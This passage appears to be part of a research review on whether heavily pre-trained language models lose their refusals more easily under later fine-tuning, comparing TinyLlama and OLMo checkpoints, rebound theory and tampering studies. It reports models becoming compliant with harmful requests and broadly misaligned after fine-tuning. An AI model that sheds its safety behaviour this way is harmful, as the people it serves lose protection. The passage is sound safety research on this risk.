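Ji and colleagues then repeated the rebound experiment on checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. In both the safety test and the film-review test, the scores of later checkpoints fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. An appendix reports a similar trend at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens, but only for film reviews.

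The learning rate differed between these checkpoints. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *TinyLlama* that a cosine schedule lowered it from 0.0004 to 0.00004. The table gives the learning rates this schedule implies.

| Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 90 | 0.00040 | Film reviews |
| 0.5 trillion | 450 | 0.00038 | Film reviews |
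| 1 trillion | 910 | 0.00031 | Film reviews |
| 2 trillion | 1,800 | 0.00013 | Film reviews, safety |
| 2.5 trillion | 2,300 | 0.00006 | Film reviews, safety |
| 3 trillion | 2,700 | 0.00004 | Film reviews, safety |

The learning rate fell by 69% between 2 and 3 trillion tokens. Since learning-rate decay makes models more sensitive to quantization and fine-tuning, the decay could explain the faster loss of safety behaviour even if the extra tokens had no effect.

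The appendix results have much less of this problem, because the learning rate fell by only 22% while the token count rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 trillion. They are therefore better evidence that token count matters, but they concern the tone of film reviews rather than safety.

The last trillion tokens of TinyLlama's training were also almost all repeats, because the model went through its roughly 950 billion tokens of data about three times. Across the three checkpoints in the safety test, k rose by half if it includes repeats, but it barely changed if it counts only distinct text, in which case the theorem predicts almost no difference between the checkpoints.

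Zhang and colleagues later found faults in this version's learning-rate scheduler and data loading, so the rates in the table are approximate. They fixed the faults, made other changes and trained a new version on 2 trillion tokens. The new version scored slightly higher on common-sense tests than the original had after 3 trillion.

A faster fall in the safety score does not always leave a model less safe, either. If one checkpoint's score falls from 90 to 50 and another's from 80 to 50, the first has lost more, but the two end up equally safe. Ji and colleagues plot each checkpoint's scores but do not estimate how much faster the later checkpoints' scores fell. The safety result comes from three checkpoints of one model's single training run, so it is suggestive at best.

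### An older checkpoint that kept more refusals

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) is about the effect of the last text used in pre-training, but its results also allow a comparison of checkpoints by length of pre-training. The researchers took checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B with 49 billion, 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens of pre-training. They trained each on another 500 million tokens and then on the same 100,000 instruction examples, which included refusals. Finally, they gave each the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of responses chosen for helpfulness, which weakened the models' refusals as a side effect.

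The table compares the youngest and oldest checkpoints when the extra 500 million tokens were ordinary web text. For the oldest, Lu and colleagues report only the final refusal rate. The starting rate could not have been above 100%, so the drop was at most the difference between 100% and the final rate.

| Harmful requests from | 49 billion tokens: refusals lost | 4 trillion tokens: final refusal rate | 4 trillion tokens: largest possible loss |
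|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 99.7% | 0.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 70.9% | 29.1 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 84.7% | 15.3 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 85.1% | 14.9 points |

On average, the older checkpoint lost less than half as much as the younger one. This is an inference from the researchers' figures, not a finding they report. The two sets of requests may differ slightly because the researchers removed some prompts that overlapped with their safety data.

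The learning rate cannot explain this result as it might explain the TinyLlama result. The 4-trillion-token checkpoint had gone through most of its learning-rate decay, while the 49-billion-token checkpoint was still near its peak learning rate. If lower learning rates and extra tokens both make safety behaviour easier to lose, the 4-trillion-token checkpoint should have lost more refusals, but it lost fewer.

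General ability is a likelier explanation. Even after instruction tuning, the earlier checkpoint scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A model that weak may learn to refuse certain phrasings without learning what makes a request harmful, and such refusals could be easy to lose. Lu and colleagues also used a very low learning rate for the preference training. In the noise experiments on small models, longer pre-training helped when the noise was weak and did harm only when it was strong, so harsher fine-tuning might reverse the result here too.

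The comparison also covers a wide range, from about 50 to 4,000 tokens per parameter by the model's nominal size. With only two checkpoints, it cannot rule out that refusals become more durable as a model first grows more capable and then less durable once it is heavily overtrained.

### Four competing predictions

Suppose a researcher gives an early and a late checkpoint the same safety training, then fine-tunes both on the same new data. The main explanations predict different results for the late checkpoint:

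| Explanation | Learns to refuse | Loses its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training makes the loss more sharply curved | Faster | Faster |
| Longer training strengthens rebound | More slowly | Faster |
| Longer training makes the model harder to change | More slowly | More slowly |
| The method of safety training matters far more | About as fast | About as fast |

An experiment that measures only how fast refusals disappear cannot separate the first two explanations.

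Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones. Most of the evidence concerns general ability, which longer-trained models lose more easily during fine-tuning. Refusals may not follow the same pattern. In Kaya's quantization experiments, for example, the rise in a model's loss did not predict how its refusals changed.

The stronger-rebound explanation is hard to reconcile with catastrophic overtraining. Springer and colleagues found that longer-trained models lose more of their pre-trained abilities, while Ji and colleagues argue that such models retain their pre-trained behaviour more strongly. Both sets of measurements could be right if later checkpoints change more in response to any new data. The unsafe replies would then change the later TinyLlama checkpoints faster for that reason, rather than because pre-training draws the models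 back to their earlier behaviour.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of a pull towards the pre-trained model. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on different subsets of a harmless instruction dataset. Examples with large gradients did the most damage, raising Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with moderate gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pre-trained model. But a model that loses the effects of safety training usually becomes more like its base model, whatever the cause. When the researchers checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pre-trained weights, they found only modest correlations, of 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the final layer.

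Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced rebound in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and explain it without compression. Their theory follows training in sequence. In its simplest form, the pull on a model's safety is

−p · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σ bᵢ²,

where p is the probability of a safe response, aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe responses, and bᵢ are the same for unsafe ones. A negative value means a pull away from safety.

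Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe responses can begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If its safe responses can also begin with any of ten equally likely tokens, the pull is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If every safe response begins with the same token, the pull is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, about eleven times as strong.

Their experiments fit this prediction. They trained models on four sets of safe responses, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. Starting from the same safety score, the models trained on less varied responses lost their safety behaviour faster, even when the new data was harmless.

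Two other results from Huang and colleagues count against the idea that models have a special tendency to return to their pre-trained behaviour. Their models quickly returned to their original safety level however long the safety training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found that safety fell faster after more safety training. Rebound also occurred in the opposite direction, as models that Huang and colleagues had trained to misbehave mostly stopped after a few steps of training on harmless data. Huang and colleagues did not vary the length of pre-training.

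Longer pre-training may make models harder to change. Consistent with this, knowledge entropy falls during pre-training, later OLMo checkpoints learned fewer new facts, and the longer-trained checkpoint kept more refusals. Lu and colleagues also replaced the extra 500 million tokens of web text with safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. This reduced the later loss of refusals by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The safety text apparently had less influence on models that had already seen more text.

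They attribute the decline to the safety text's shrinking share of all pre-training. Adding 5 million tokens of safety text at 49 billion tokens of pre-training also had almost no effect, and its share was close to that of 500 million tokens at 4 trillion. But the checkpoint with the most pre-training lost few refusals even after training on web text, especially on AdvBench, so the safety text had little loss to prevent. The 3.0-point gain at 504 billion tokens also varied too much between runs to be clearly different from zero.

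**The method of safety training.** Several experiments show that the method affects how much safety behaviour a model later loses when the amount of pre-training is fixed. In one, Lu and colleagues trained two copies of the 49-billion-token checkpoint on the same web text and safety text, in opposite orders. After preference training, refusal had fallen by an average of 21 points in the copy trained on safety text last and 36 points in the copy trained on it first. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic reduced refusal by 6 points when safety text came last and by 17 when web text came last. However, the copy trained on safety text last also refused more harmless requests after preference training.

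Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a related result for other abilities in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They mixed some of the post-training data into the pre-training of models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In tests on music data, this hardly changed the smaller models' performance right after post-training, but it reduced how much they forgot during later fine-tuning. In Sam and colleagues' pre-training experiments, the timing of safety data also affected how well refusals survived.

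Token count may still matter. Changing the order of the text altered the loss of refusals by 15 points, while the difference between the youngest and oldest checkpoints was at least 17 points. If the difference between checkpoints reflects token count at all, longer pre-training made the refusals more durable.

### Why existing chat models cannot settle the question

The chat models in the quantization and fine-tuning studies can't replace a controlled test, because nearly all the small ones are heavily overtrained. The ratios below use each model's nominal size and its developer's published token count. Alibaba publishes one token count for each Qwen generation, so some of the smaller Qwen models may have been trained on fewer tokens.

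| Chat model | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 trillion | about 890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 trillion | about 2,600 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | up to 9 trillion | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | about 4,500 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 trillion | about 6,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | about 9,000 |
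| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | about 21,000 |

Even the lowest of these ratios is 14 times the compute-optimal value. These studies show how easily overtrained models lose their refusals, but they include no comparable model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so they can't show whether overtraining is the reason. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B also leaves out the pre-training of the larger model that Meta pruned to make it.

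Comparing the models in the table does little to answer the question. Of the three models Kaya quantized, only Qwen2.5-3B became clearly more compliant, and its ratio is between the other two. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B, which has the higher ratio. The models also differ in data, architecture and safety training, any of which could explain the results.

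Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences but adds others. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, or about 210 and 1,900 tokens per parameter respectively. In TamperBench, the 70B model produced more harmful answers after tampering, the opposite of what we would expect if overtraining made safety behaviour easier to lose. But the benchmark's judge gives better answers higher scores, which could account for the gap.

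A fine-tuning method can also affect some architectures more than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares how easily narrow fine-tuning makes eight open models misbehave more broadly. The models differed greatly, with no clear link to size. Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate barely changed, from 13.5% before fine-tuning to 13.7% after. The paper suggests that LoRA, the fine-tuning method it used, may have had less effect on this model than on the others. If so, the result is weak evidence of how durable the model's safety training is.
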